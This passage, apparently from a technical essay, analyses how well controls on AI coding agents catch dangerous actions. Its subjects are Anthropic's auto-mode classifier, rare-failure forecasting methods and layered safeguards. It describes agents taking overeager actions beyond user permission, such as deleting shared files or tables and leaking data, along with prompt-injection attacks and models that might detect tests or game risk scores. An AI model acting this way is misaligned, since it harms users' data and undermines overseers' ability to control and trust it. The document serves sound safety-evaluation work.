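| Real overeager actions, March | 52 | 17% |
| Unclear permission, November | 24 | 54% |
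| Unclear permission, April, actions the classifier saw | 91 | 70% |
| Unclear permission, April, all actions | 142 | 81% |

Much of the spread comes from differences in the cases tested. Suppose a classifier misses 70% of dangerous actions where permission is unclear and 5% of all other dangerous actions. The same classifier would miss 17% of the dangerous actions in a test set where 18% of them have unclear permission, and 70% in a set where all of them do. Ji and colleagues make this point too, and say that their figure does not contradict Anthropic's.

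The definition of danger also differs. Anthropic's testers saw commands that almost anyone would call dangerous. In the outside tests, cancelling a job can be right or wrong depending on who owns it, and the answer key may rely on a rule that the user never stated. Adding those rules cut Claude Code's miss rate from 67% to 8% with the same actions and classifier.

Finally, the tests differ in scope. The 81% figure is the relevant one for the whole system in that test, because a user loses data whether the classifier misjudged the action or never saw it. The 70% figure covers only the actions the classifier saw, so it is the one an engineer needs to improve the classifier. Fixing the other 51 misses requires changing which actions auto mode checks.

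### Anthropic's case for using auto mode

Anthropic argues that auto mode should be judged against what users actually do. In its August data, users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off altogether.

People could approve 97% of requests without being careless, because most requests are safe, so the tester experiment is better evidence of how carefully they review. If its rates held in real use, 86% of dangerous commands would get past a typical reviewer and 11% would get past the classifier. Auto mode blocked only 19% in the worst outside test, but even that is an improvement for someone who has turned off all checks.

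The argument is much weaker for a careful reviewer. In March, Anthropic said auto mode was arguably a step backwards for people who examine every action, and it still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points to the remaining 11% and wants more independent confirmation of the claims about prompt injection.

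The decision now affects far more people than it did in March. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal sessions in auto mode unless a setting changes this, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Some of those users were careful reviewers, and the published data do not show whether they are now safer. Anthropic wrote in May that "any probabilistic defense has a non-zero miss rate", and it also relies on limits to what the agent can reach, such as sandboxes.

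### Which claims the evidence supports

| Evidence | Supports | Does not support |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | In March, auto mode blocked few ordinary actions by Anthropic employees | The same false alarm rate at other companies |
| 52 overeager actions | In March, auto mode missed roughly 8% to 30% of the kinds of overeager action that Anthropic noticed | A miss rate for any one rule, for unnoticed failures or for the current version |
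| 1,000 synthetic leaks | Auto mode catches most leaks of the generated kinds | A miss rate for deletions or other failures |
| 1,053 paid testers | Auto mode blocks clearly dangerous commands far more often than people doing unfamiliar paid work | Auto mode is safer than a careful developer |
| Flagged sessions | Among flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was less common in auto mode | Auto mode caused the difference |
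| Apollo's attacks | The repairs also helped against unseen attacks | A 7% miss rate in ordinary use |
| 72 injection scenarios | These attacks rarely succeed against recent Claude models | The classifier stopped them, or would stop new kinds of attack |
| Ji and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Auto mode often allows actions beyond the user's permission when the request leaves the limits unstated | A miss rate for ordinary requests |
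| Wu and colleagues | A classifier that reads only requests and commands can miss harm hidden inside a tool | A miss rate for Anthropic's own classifier |

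## How can a failure that never appears in testing be estimated?

Suppose one prompt in a hundred million leads a model to comply with a request it should refuse. A test with a million prompts would probably contain no such prompt, but ten billion prompts in real use would contain about a hundred. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) uses this example to explain why the worst failures may never appear in a test. By the zero-miss bound, a company would need about 300 million prompts without a failure to show that the failure rate is below one in a hundred million.

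A company can learn more from a smaller test by testing the stages of a failure separately, extrapolating from near misses, searching for failures deliberately, or proving that some inputs are safe. Each method replaces missing cases with an assumption, and a wrong assumption can make the estimate far too low.

### Testing a failure in stages

Some failures take several steps. To leak customer records, the company's coding agent might have to find a password, log in to the live database, copy the records and send them to an outside address. If the agent never finds the password during testing, the clean result provides no evidence about the other three steps. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a similar problem in tests of security agents. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing states from earlier in a task, but most of the time it had never reached the state it was supposed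 to reuse.

In milestone testing, the tester prepares the situation at the start of each stage and runs the agent from there. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what a company can conclude if every run fails. Its example has four milestones with ten failed attempts at each, a record taken from 2024 tests of Google's Gemini 1.0 models. An attempt is one try at one milestone. The paper calculates how many attempts an agent could make in real use while its chance of completing the whole task stays below 1%, at 97.5% confidence.

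If every failure sends the agent back to the start, the record supports 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, it supports only 10. The calculation goes like this:

1. Suppose the agent passes each milestone with probability *p*. It fails all 40 test attempts with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>40</sup>, which is 2.5% when *p* is 8.8%. The test therefore can't rule out an agent that passes each milestone 8.8% of the time.
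2. If failures restart the task, this agent needs four successes in a row. The chance of that is 0.088<sup>4</sup>, or about one in 16,600. A run of four can start at 166 places in 169 attempts, so the total chance is at most 166/16,600, or 1%.
3. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs any four successes, in any positions. The chance of at least four is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11.

With 169 attempts, the same agent would complete the task more than 99.9% of the time if it kept its progress after each failure. When the risk is small, doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles it if each failure restarts the task, but multiplies it by about 16 if the agent keeps its progress.

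The difference is even larger for long campaigns. To keep the risk of a four-milestone task below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues need about 1,200 failed test attempts if failures restart the task, and about 16 million if they don't. A coding agent usually leaves its files and notes in place after a failed step, so the company should assume the agent keeps its progress unless something wipes the workspace.

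All these numbers assume that the agent is no more likely to succeed from the states it reaches by itself than from the prepared ones, which Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption. Milestone tests don't check this. For example, a tester who prepares the third stage of the data leak might leave out a note about the database that the agent would have written for itself in the second stage. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work by Højmark and colleagues, which found that milestone estimates can understate how often agents complete the whole task.

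Success at different stages can also have a common cause. Suppose an agent has an administrator's password in 10% of campaigns, which gets it through both stages of a two-stage task, and fails both stages without it. Each stage has a 10% success rate when tested from a fresh start. Multiplying these rates gives 1%, but the agent completes the task in 10% of campaigns. The calculation is also invalid if the agent can skip a stage, find another route or learn from its failures.

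Milestone testing doesn't help with failures that take only one step. An agent can delete a shared folder with a single command, so the company has no stages to test.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test can contain useful information about a failure even if the failure never happens. A model that refuses a request might have had a one-in-a-million chance of complying with it, or a one-in-ten chance. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these chances to forecast how close the worst request in a much larger deployment will come to causing a failure. Their method has four steps:

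1. Draw test requests from the same source as the requests in real use.
2. For each request, measure the probability *p* that the model produces the harmful output.
3. Take the ten highest probabilities and convert each to a score, −log(−log *p*).
4. Plot the scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high, fit a straight line, and extend it to rarer requests.

The straight line comes from extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the highest scores follow this pattern even if the rest do not.

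Suppose that, in a test with 1,000 requests, the tenth-highest probability is one in a million and the highest is one in 10,000. The exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, for a tenfold increase in rarity. If the line stays straight, each further tenfold increase multiplies the exponent by two thirds again:

| Rarity of the request | Chance of a harmful output | Source |
|---|---|---|
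| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

No request in this test had more than a 0.01% chance of causing harm, but a company expecting a million requests should plan for a request with a chance of several per cent of doing so.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. On average, though, the extreme-value forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude,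 or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

From 1,000 test requests, they also forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 requests, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. This chance can be high even when no single request is very dangerous, because small risks add up.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and looked for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

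Another experiment is closer to the behaviour of agents. Jones and colleagues gave a Claude model different system prompts, the standing instructions a developer writes for an application, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 when no tested prompt had raised that probability above 50%, which is when a company most needs a forecast.

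### When the line points too low

The forecast depends on the line staying straight beyond the test data and on the test including the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecast can fail badly on real chats. They took user prompts marked as toxic from a public collection and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen because the error was large, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for the other 2,050.

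In Jones and colleagues' misuse experiments, a model following a fixed set of instructions wrote the prompts, so the small test sets probably resembled the large ones more closely than a small sample of real chats resembles a large one. If a dangerous kind of request makes up one in 10,000 prompts, a test with 1,000 prompts will usually contain none. The line fitted to the test results then describes only the other requests, even if it fits them well.

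Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly divide a large set of prompts into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. On the toxic chats, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of about three.

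A model can become more predictable by becoming more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard against this, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%. They also recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training, since the model might learn to lower its risk score without becoming safer.

The coding company could apply the extreme-value method to its action classifier by measuring how close each test deletion came to getting past it. However, the company has only 60 test deletions, so the ten that came closest would be a sixth of the set. A line fitted to those ten would reflect fairly ordinary deletions and predict the rarest ones poorly.

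### Making a rare output common

Extreme-value forecasts need a probability for each request, but small probabilities are slow to measure by simple sampling. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They picked outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and established the true values by running very small models on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They then limited each estimation method to 65,536 model runs, too few for simple sampling to produce most of these outputs even once.

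The methods that worked best used importance sampling. They sampled inputs more likely to produce the rare output, then gave each result less weight to correct for that choice. Wu and Hilton also fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations and extrapolated from it. This did worse, but it can give an estimate even when a search finds no input that produces the output.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, apply importance sampling to full answers from chat models. They make an unsafe version of a model by adding a vector to its activations, sample answers from that version, and have a judge model mark the harmful ones. The estimate for the original model is

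(1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*) × *P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)

where *k* is the number of answers, *h*(*x*) is 1 if answer *x* is harmful and 0 otherwise, and *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities that the original and unsafe versions give that answer. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and each is 1,000 times less likely to come from the original. The estimate is 50/500 × 1/1,000, or one in 10,000. Simple sampling would usually find no harmful answers in 500 attempts.

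The method matched the results of simple sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It also addresses a weakness of ordinary tests, which often take only one answer per request. When Angell and colleagues took only Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. That rose to 74% of requests producing at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

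Small changes in wording also had large effects on the estimates. For one request about making people feel inferior, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was five in a trillion. It was 1.5 in a thousand for the most harmful of 25 rewordings. The lower figure is uncertain because Angell and colleagues checked their estimates only for requests that produced at least one harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary samples. But the size of the change suggests that a company should test several wordings of a request before treating a low estimate as reassuring.

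Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to accurately forecast the worst risk among requests they had set aside. However, they split the rewordings at random, so both groups probably contained versions of the same original requests. The result is weaker evidence about how well the forecasts would work for new kinds of request.

The method requires access to the model's weights, so a company that rents a model through an online service can't use it. Its results also depend on the judge. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers, not on agent runs with many steps.

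Importance sampling can fail completely for much rarer outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returned to Wu and Hilton's small models and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest outputs. The paper's alternative divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. At each step, the program keeps the activations that come closest to producing the output and generates new ones near them. If one activation in ten is close enough at each of nine steps, the final probability is one in a billion.

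This method was less biased than Wu and Hilton's best activation method, which tended to overestimate the rarest probabilities. But when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, the older method scored better. A company deciding whether to release a dangerous system might reasonably prefer an estimate that errs on the high side. This approach has been tested only on single tokens from models with one to four layers, so it can't yet supply a failure rate for a coding agent.

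### When a failed search is good evidence

The company can pay skilled testers to look for a deletion that its classifier misses, instead of sampling typical cases. If they find one and can reproduce it, the company knows the failure is possible. If they find nothing, either the classifier is sound or the search was poor.

Kaur gives the formula for telling these apart. Let *q*<sub>1</sub> be the chance that the search succeeds on a faulty system, and *q*<sub>0</sub> the chance that it succeeds on an acceptable one. An acceptable system can still have a few rare failures, so *q*<sub>0</sub> need not be zero. After *n* independent searches that find nothing, the odds that the system is faulty are multiplied by

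[(1 − *q*<sub>1</sub>) / (1 − *q*<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>*n*</sup>

For the red-team campaign described earlier, with *q*<sub>1</sub> = 0.9 and *q*<sub>0</sub> = 0.1, this gives the ninefold shift from a single failed search. A tester using a fixed set of prompts to decide between harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful output to get equally strong evidence.

The difference between the two success rates matters more than how often the search succeeds:

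| Success on a faulty system | Success on an acceptable system | Failed searches | Odds of a fault divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 2 | 81 |
| 90% | 85% | 1 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 7.6 |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 1 |

Kaur chose these rates to illustrate the formula. To find its own *q*<sub>1</sub>, the company needs a system with a known fault. It could make a copy of its action classifier that ignores deletions of database tables, then ask testers to look for faults in the copy without telling them about the change. If they rarely find the fault, their failure to find one in the real classifier is weak evidence that none exists.

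The company also has to allow for uncertainty in *q*<sub>1</sub>. If ten independent searches all find the planted fault, the zero-miss bound shows only that *q*<sub>1</sub> is at least 74%. With a *q*<sub>0</sub> of 10%, one failed search on the real classifier would divide the odds of a fault by at least 3.5, rather than 9. Supporting the full factor of 9 would take about 29 searches, all successful. The searches have to be done separately by people who don't share notes, which makes them expensive.

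A planted fault is useful only if it is about as hard to find as a real one. Engineers tend to plant faults they can easily imagine, and testers can probably imagine them too. The company should plant several kinds, including copies of real faults it has repaired. If a model detects the test and suppresses the faulty behaviour, a *q*<sub>1</sub> measured on a reference model that doesn't do this will be too high.

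Estimating *q*<sub>0</sub> is harder, because the company would need a system it already knows is acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for *q*<sub>0</sub> when no good estimate exists, which makes the failed search weaker evidence. Kaur also notes that AI laboratories often build models with known dangerous capabilities for comparison, but almost never report how often their searches succeed on these models.

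Searching for failures doesn't measure how often they will happen in real use. Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to matter, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

### Proving that some inputs are safe

For ordinary software, engineers can sometimes prove that a whole group of inputs never causes a failure, so they need to sample only the remaining inputs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) calculates how much testing this saves.

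To show with 95% confidence that a program fails on at most one input in a billion, sampling alone requires about three billion runs without a failure. Now suppose engineers prove that the program is safe on all but a share *w* of the inputs it meets in use. The overall failure rate is *w* multiplied by the failure rate within that share, so the number of clean runs needed falls to 3*w* divided by the target rate:

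| Share of inputs without a proof | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| All of them | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion or less | None |

Ray and Thakkar's tool, DiSE, automates this. In one example, a program always returns "safe" for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of the total. DiSE proves this with one call to a solver, which checks logical statements. For the remaining inputs, the program uses a condition that the solver can't analyse, so DiSE samples only those. Ordinary sampling would reach them about once in 176 runs.

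DiSE works on programs that always give the same output for the same input, take whole numbers within fixed limits, and use fairly simple arithmetic. Engineers must also know how often each input occurs in use. These requirements exclude a lot of software. Ray and Thakkar could evaluate 126 of the 601 programs in a public collection, and they had to assume how often each input occurs. DiSE gave an exact answer for 59 of the 126.

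Only some agent controls are simple enough for this kind of proof:

| Control | What engineers could prove | What would still need testing |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit | Every payment above $1,000 goes to a person | Whether the person refuses bad payments; harm from smaller ones |
| Cap on tool calls | The agent can't exceed the cap | Harm within the cap |
| List of permitted commands | Commands not on the list never run without further checks | Harm from permitted commands |
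| Folder restriction | The control refuses every deletion outside the project folder | Deletions inside the folder |
| Probe or guard model | Very little with this method | Almost everything |

The limits on payments and tool calls compare numbers, so they fit the method well. The command list and folder restriction work on text, which a program must first interpret. Engineers would also have to prove that the program interprets the text correctly, since an unusual file path might appear to stay inside the folder but point outside it. The proof covers only the program that makes the decision, so it can't show that a permitted command is harmless. For example, the file-search command has an option to delete files.

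A simple control can still reduce how much testing a complicated one needs. Suppose the company proves that its folder restriction works, and that only one action in 1,000 is a deletion inside the project folder. To show that harmful deletions get through in fewer than one action in a million, it would need to test about 3,000 random deletions inside the folder and find that no harmful ones were allowed. Without the proof, it would need to test about three million random actions.

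That saving depends on the one-in-1,000 share, which the company has to estimate from its logs. If a new model deletes files ten times as often, the same test supports a limit of only one in 100,000. Ray and Thakkar assume the input frequencies are known exactly and leave uncertain ones to future work. An attacker can also aim every attempt at the part without a proof. Sampling normal use gives no guarantee against that attacker, but the folder restriction still blocks every deletion outside the project folder.

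## How should missing data change confidence in a control?

Suppose the coding company tests two of its controls. The prompt-injection detector misses 23 of 100 attacks. The action classifier catches all eight of the only eight database table deletions the company could put together. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 31% for both controls. The detector's miss rate is also at least 16%, at the same confidence, so the detector is weak. But the classifier might miss almost no table deletions or nearly a third of them, so the company doesn't know how strong it is.

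If the company only wants to know how bad things could be tomorrow, it can treat the detector and the classifier alike, but they need different next steps. More test cases won't help the detector, which needs repair. The classifier needs more test cases, and repairing it now would be guesswork because the company has no example of a table deletion the classifier missed.

A control of unknown strength can also be a better choice than a familiar one. If the company's reviewers perform about as well as Anthropic's paid testers, who missed 86% of dangerous commands, it would be a mistake to reject as unproven a classifier that misses at most 31% and rely on the reviewers instead.

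### A record for each control

To keep the two statements apart, the company can write a short record for each control and each kind of failure. These are two invented records for the same classifier:

| | Shared files | Database tables |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | Deletes a file that other users can open, without a request to do so | Deletes a table in a live database, without a request to do so |
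| Independent failure cases | 60, none missed | 8, none missed |
| Source | 35 from the company's logs, 25 synthetic | All synthetic |
| Upper bound on the miss rate (95%) | 4.9% | 31% |
| Date and versions | November 2026, classifier version 4, agent model version 2 | The same |
| Claim supported | Misses fewer than 5% of file deletions like these | Catches at least two thirds of table deletions like these |

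Without the second column, a reader would probably assume the 4.9% covers every kind of deletion. A failure with no cases still gets a column, with an upper bound of 100% and "none" in the last row.

Kaur proposes a longer template, with 22 entries, for tests that find no harmful output. The entries include the exact number of failures and trials, counted in the same unit, and a second bound that allows for related cases. Another entry, which current practice lacks, is for failures that are probably too rare for any feasible test to detect. There, the developer states this and names the other evidence it relies on.

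The company can use the row for date and versions to see when a record has expired. When the classifier changes, the company can rerun the stored cases in minutes, unless engineers used those cases to make the change. When the agent's model changes, the company also needs some new cases.

### How the stakes change the evidence needed

A bound of 31% may be good enough for temporary files and far too high for customer records. Kaur's decision rule turns that difference into a number of test cases. Let *L* be the cost of approving an inadequate control, divided by the cost of needlessly delaying an adequate one. Approval makes sense if its expected cost is no higher than the expected cost of delay:

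P(inadequate, given the result) × *L* ≤ P(adequate, given the result)

In other words, the odds of inadequacy after the test must be no higher than 1/*L*. If *O* is the odds before the test, the result has to multiply them by no more than

τ = 1 / (*L* × *O*)

Suppose the company calls the classifier adequate if it misses 1% of deletions and inadequate if it misses 5%. Each catch then multiplies the odds of inadequacy by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The number of catches needed, with no misses, is ln(*L* × *O*) / ln(0.99/0.95):

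| *L* | Chance of inadequacy before the test | τ | Cases needed, with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1 | 56 |
| 100 | 20% | 0.04 | 79 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.01 | 112 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.0025 | 146 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.001 | 168 |

The company's 60 clean cases divide the odds against the control by about 12. If the odds were even at the start, approval is justified only if a wrong approval is at most 12 times as bad as a needless delay. A single miss multiplies the odds against the control by 5, and offsetting it takes about 39 more catches.

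Raising the stakes tenfold adds only 56 cases. Tightening the definition of an adequate control adds many more. If the company wants to tell a miss rate of 0.1% from one of 0.5%, the requirement in the first row of the table rises from 56 cases to 574. High stakes often lead to both increases, since a company that fears a failure will usually also tolerate fewer misses.

The company can also lower *L*. If it backs up every folder before the agent touches it, a missed deletion might destroy an hour of work instead of a week's. Reducing *L* from 1,000 to 10 means the company needs 112 fewer failure cases, and a backup is probably cheaper than finding those. Using the agent more raises *L*, because a wrong approval does about ten times as much damage if the agent handles ten times as many tasks.

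Both inputs are judgements, so a team that wants to launch can choose values that favour approval. With an *L* of 100 and odds of 1 in 100, τ is 1 and the control passes without any test. Both numbers should therefore be set before the test by people in the company who have no launch deadline.

### What prior knowledge can add

The odds *O* reflect the company's earlier knowledge. For example, it may know that the previous version of the classifier worked well, or that the same model is good at spotting file deletions. This knowledge has the most influence when there are few cases, which is also when the company is least able to check it.

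Software reliability researchers have developed a cautious way to use such knowledge, called conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian calculation requires a probability for every possible miss rate, which nobody can really supply. The conservative version requires only a partial statement, such as "we are 80% sure that the miss rate is at most 1%", and then assumes the least favourable set of probabilities that fits it.

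For a claim that the miss rate is at most 5%, the least favourable case puts the whole 80% at exactly 1% and the remaining 20% just above 5%, where a bad classifier is most likely to pass. If *c* is the initial confidence, the confidence in the claim after *n* catches and no misses is

*c* × 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> / (*c* × 0.99<sup>*n*</sup> + (1 − *c*) × 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>)

| Initial confidence that the miss rate is at most 1% | After 10 catches | After 60 catches | After 150 catches |
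|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 75% | 99% |
| 50% | 60% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 80% | 86% | 98% | 99.9% |

A sceptic who starts with 20% confidence in a control and an optimist who starts with 80% are still 59 percentage points apart after 10 catches. The optimist can then report 86% confidence, but only 6 of those percentage points come from testing. After 150 catches, the two nearly agree.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why engineers have few good reasons for a strong initial opinion about software's reliability. A mechanical part tends to fail when some measurable stress gets too high, so tests at one stress level provide evidence about nearby levels. Software fails when particular combinations of events trigger a design fault, so success on one input may provide little evidence about a similar one. New systems also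 often have no close predecessor. Even when there is an earlier version, a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. The record of version 3 of the company's classifier is therefore weak evidence about version 4, particularly if engineers changed the classifier in response to misses.

Littlewood and Strigini were writing about systems such as aircraft controls, which were required to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. Such a strict requirement is defensible because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. But no feasible amount of testing could show that a system meets the requirement. Combining tests with records of past repairs, models of the system's structure and evidence of good engineering allowed stronger claims, but they still fell far short of the requirement.

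In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini found that this conclusion still held, but said they would now put more emphasis on confidence in a claim as distinct from the claim itself. They added that careful design and review are evidence that a program has no faults at all, but not direct evidence that it fails less often than, say, once in 10,000 uses.

This distinction favours simple controls. A short program, such as the company's folder restriction, could be free of faults, and a proof or a careful review makes that more likely. A guard model almost certainly has some misses, and careful development is weak evidence of how many. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that is similarly cautious about predictions from development data, such as how quickly engineers find defects. The standard gives no guidance on these methods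 because their results did not deserve confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that a calculation showing limited grounds for confidence is useful. Some engineers they respect want to drop probabilities for design faults altogether, because they think the numbers make it easy for people to delude themselves. The table above shows that this danger is real, but I agree with Littlewood and Strigini, provided that the initial opinion appears next to the result.

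### Do several controls make up for thin evidence on each?

Companies often add layers of controls, hoping to avoid the problem. Their miss rates can be multiplied only if the controls miss failures independently, meaning that a failure that gets past one is no harder than usual for the others to catch. In that case, three controls that each miss 10% of failures would together miss only one in 1,000.

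Anthropic's tester study allows a check, because it reports how people and the classifier did on the same 1,053 dangerous commands:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| People approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Anthropic published the totals and the numbers of commands that only people missed (800) and only the classifier missed (6). The other two numbers follow by subtraction. People missed 910 of the 1,053 commands (86.4%), and the classifier missed 116 (11.0%). If the misses were independent, both would miss about 100 commands (86.4% × 11.0% of 1,053), but both actually missed 110.

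The closeness of these two numbers is weaker support for multiplying than it seems. The joint misses can't exceed the classifier's total of 116, so assuming independence could not have underestimated them by more than 16. Commands that fooled people were apparently harder for the classifier too, since it missed 12% of the commands that people approved and 4% of those they refused. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the trials were independent.

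The people would have added very little as a second layer. They refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands, but only 5% (6 of 116) of those the classifier missed. Anthropic also compared the two side by side rather than in sequence. People who know a classifier has already checked a command might look even less carefully.

With two strong controls, the error from assuming independence can be much larger. If each misses 5% of 1,000 failures, independence predicts two or three joint misses, but there could be as many as 50. Suppose 90% of deletions are easy and each control misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each control misses half:

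- Each control misses 5.9% of deletions overall.
- Multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.35%.
- The true joint miss rate is 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.5², or 2.5%, about seven times as high.

The controls in this example tend to fail on the same cases even though they don't influence each other. Two guard models built on similar language models probably would too. Engineers have met the same problem with independently written versions of a program. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reports clear evidence that several versions are more reliable than one, but no agreement on how much more.

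Extra layers can also introduce new failures. Lee and colleagues interviewed 35 developers at IBM, and 17 worried that their controls were inconsistent, often because the controls were language models. One described adding such a control as "introducing another point of failure".

Multiplying two controls' miss rates still gives the joint miss rate if the second rate is measured only on the failures that the first control missed. In the tester study, that second rate is 110/116, or 95%, not 86%. Financial auditors use a similar formula. The appendix to PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a standard on sampling from the US regulator of company audits, multiplies several risks to get the overall risk that an error remains in the accounts. It defines the risk for the auditor's detailed tests as the chance of missing an error that earlier checks have missed.

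Finding enough of these cases is difficult. To show that reviewers miss fewer than 10% of the deletions that get past the classifier, the company would need 29 such deletions, all caught by the reviewers. If the classifier misses 5% of failure cases, the company would need about 580 of them to get those 29.

The company can also test both controls together and count only the failures that get past both. Sixty cases with no joint misses give an upper bound of 4.9% for the pair, the same bound as for a single control. Without a joint test, the company can still say that the pair misses no more than the better control. Layers are therefore worth having, but the company needs the usual 2,995 cases to claim that the pair misses fewer than one failure in 1,000, unless it can justify assuming that the controls miss failures independently.

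### What to do about a gap

When the record for a control is too thin for the stakes, the company has several options:

| Response | What it costs | Data it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower claim, with matching limits on use | People do the excluded tasks | None about the excluded tasks |
| Fixed prohibition | Every legitimate action of that kind | Blocked attempts, which reviewers can label |
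| Human approval | Reviewers' time and delays | A decision on every request, often a careless one |
| Limited, monitored release | Some real failures, plus the monitoring | Real cases, at the rate at which they naturally occur |
| No deployment | All the benefits of the agent | Only what the company generates in tests |

A narrower claim protects people only if the agent's permissions are narrowed to match. If the classifier's record supports only a claim about files, the agent should have no access to the live database. Otherwise the company has only added a disclaimer. One IBM developer whose team had added a disclaimer called it "a crappy solution".

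Limits on the agent make it less useful. Of the 35 developers in Lee and colleagues' study, 12 described a trade-off between controls and the agent's performance, and 22 mentioned the engineering work involved. One said of an agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is". Another team had replaced its flexible agent with a predefined workflow.

A fixed prohibition may be the best starting point for rare, severe failures, because it provides examples of attempted failures without the damage. If the company blocks every deletion of a database table and logs each attempt with its trajectory, reviewers can later sort the attempts into harmful and legitimate ones. The company can then use them to test the classifier before it replaces the prohibition. This works only if the agent can still attempt a deletion, because removing the delete command from its tools would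 leave no attempts to log.

A simple program must also be able to enforce the prohibition. Anthropic has a category of "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, such as sending private code to an outside service. The user's permission is therefore irrelevant, but the classifier still has to detect the leak, so its miss rate still matters.

Human approval produces a label for every request, but those labels may be worse than none. If reviewers approve most dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did, a classifier trained on their decisions would learn to allow such commands. Reviewers might pay more attention if they were asked less often. Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, so people review the sessions where something may be wrong.

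A limited release gives the most realistic data, and OpenAI took this route when it restored access to its long-running model after a pause. How quickly the data arrive depends on the base rate. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions a day:

| Harmful attempts | Time to collect 60 failure cases | Failures that get through at a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 actions | 2 months | 3 |
| 1 in 100,000 actions | 20 months | 3 |
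| 1 in a million actions | 16 years | 3 |

These times hold only if the monitor notices every attempt. The release is a practical way to learn about the most common of these failures, if the company can tolerate three of them. The company would have changed its agent many times before it had enough cases of the rarest.

Repairing each miss as it appears also brings smaller and smaller gains. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from a command-and-control system, as engineers repaired faults, the average time between failures rose from 289 units after 6,380 units of total running time to 1,054 units after 74,364. The system became less than four times as reliable with almost 12 times as much testing, because the common faults had shown up early and the remaining ones were rare.

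If none of this produces enough evidence, the remaining choices are to deploy with limited confidence or not to deploy. Littlewood and Strigini add that society could accept a weaker safety requirement for a system's first years of use. They see this as a political decision about acceptable risk, which people should make openly instead of overstating the technical evidence to meet the original requirement.

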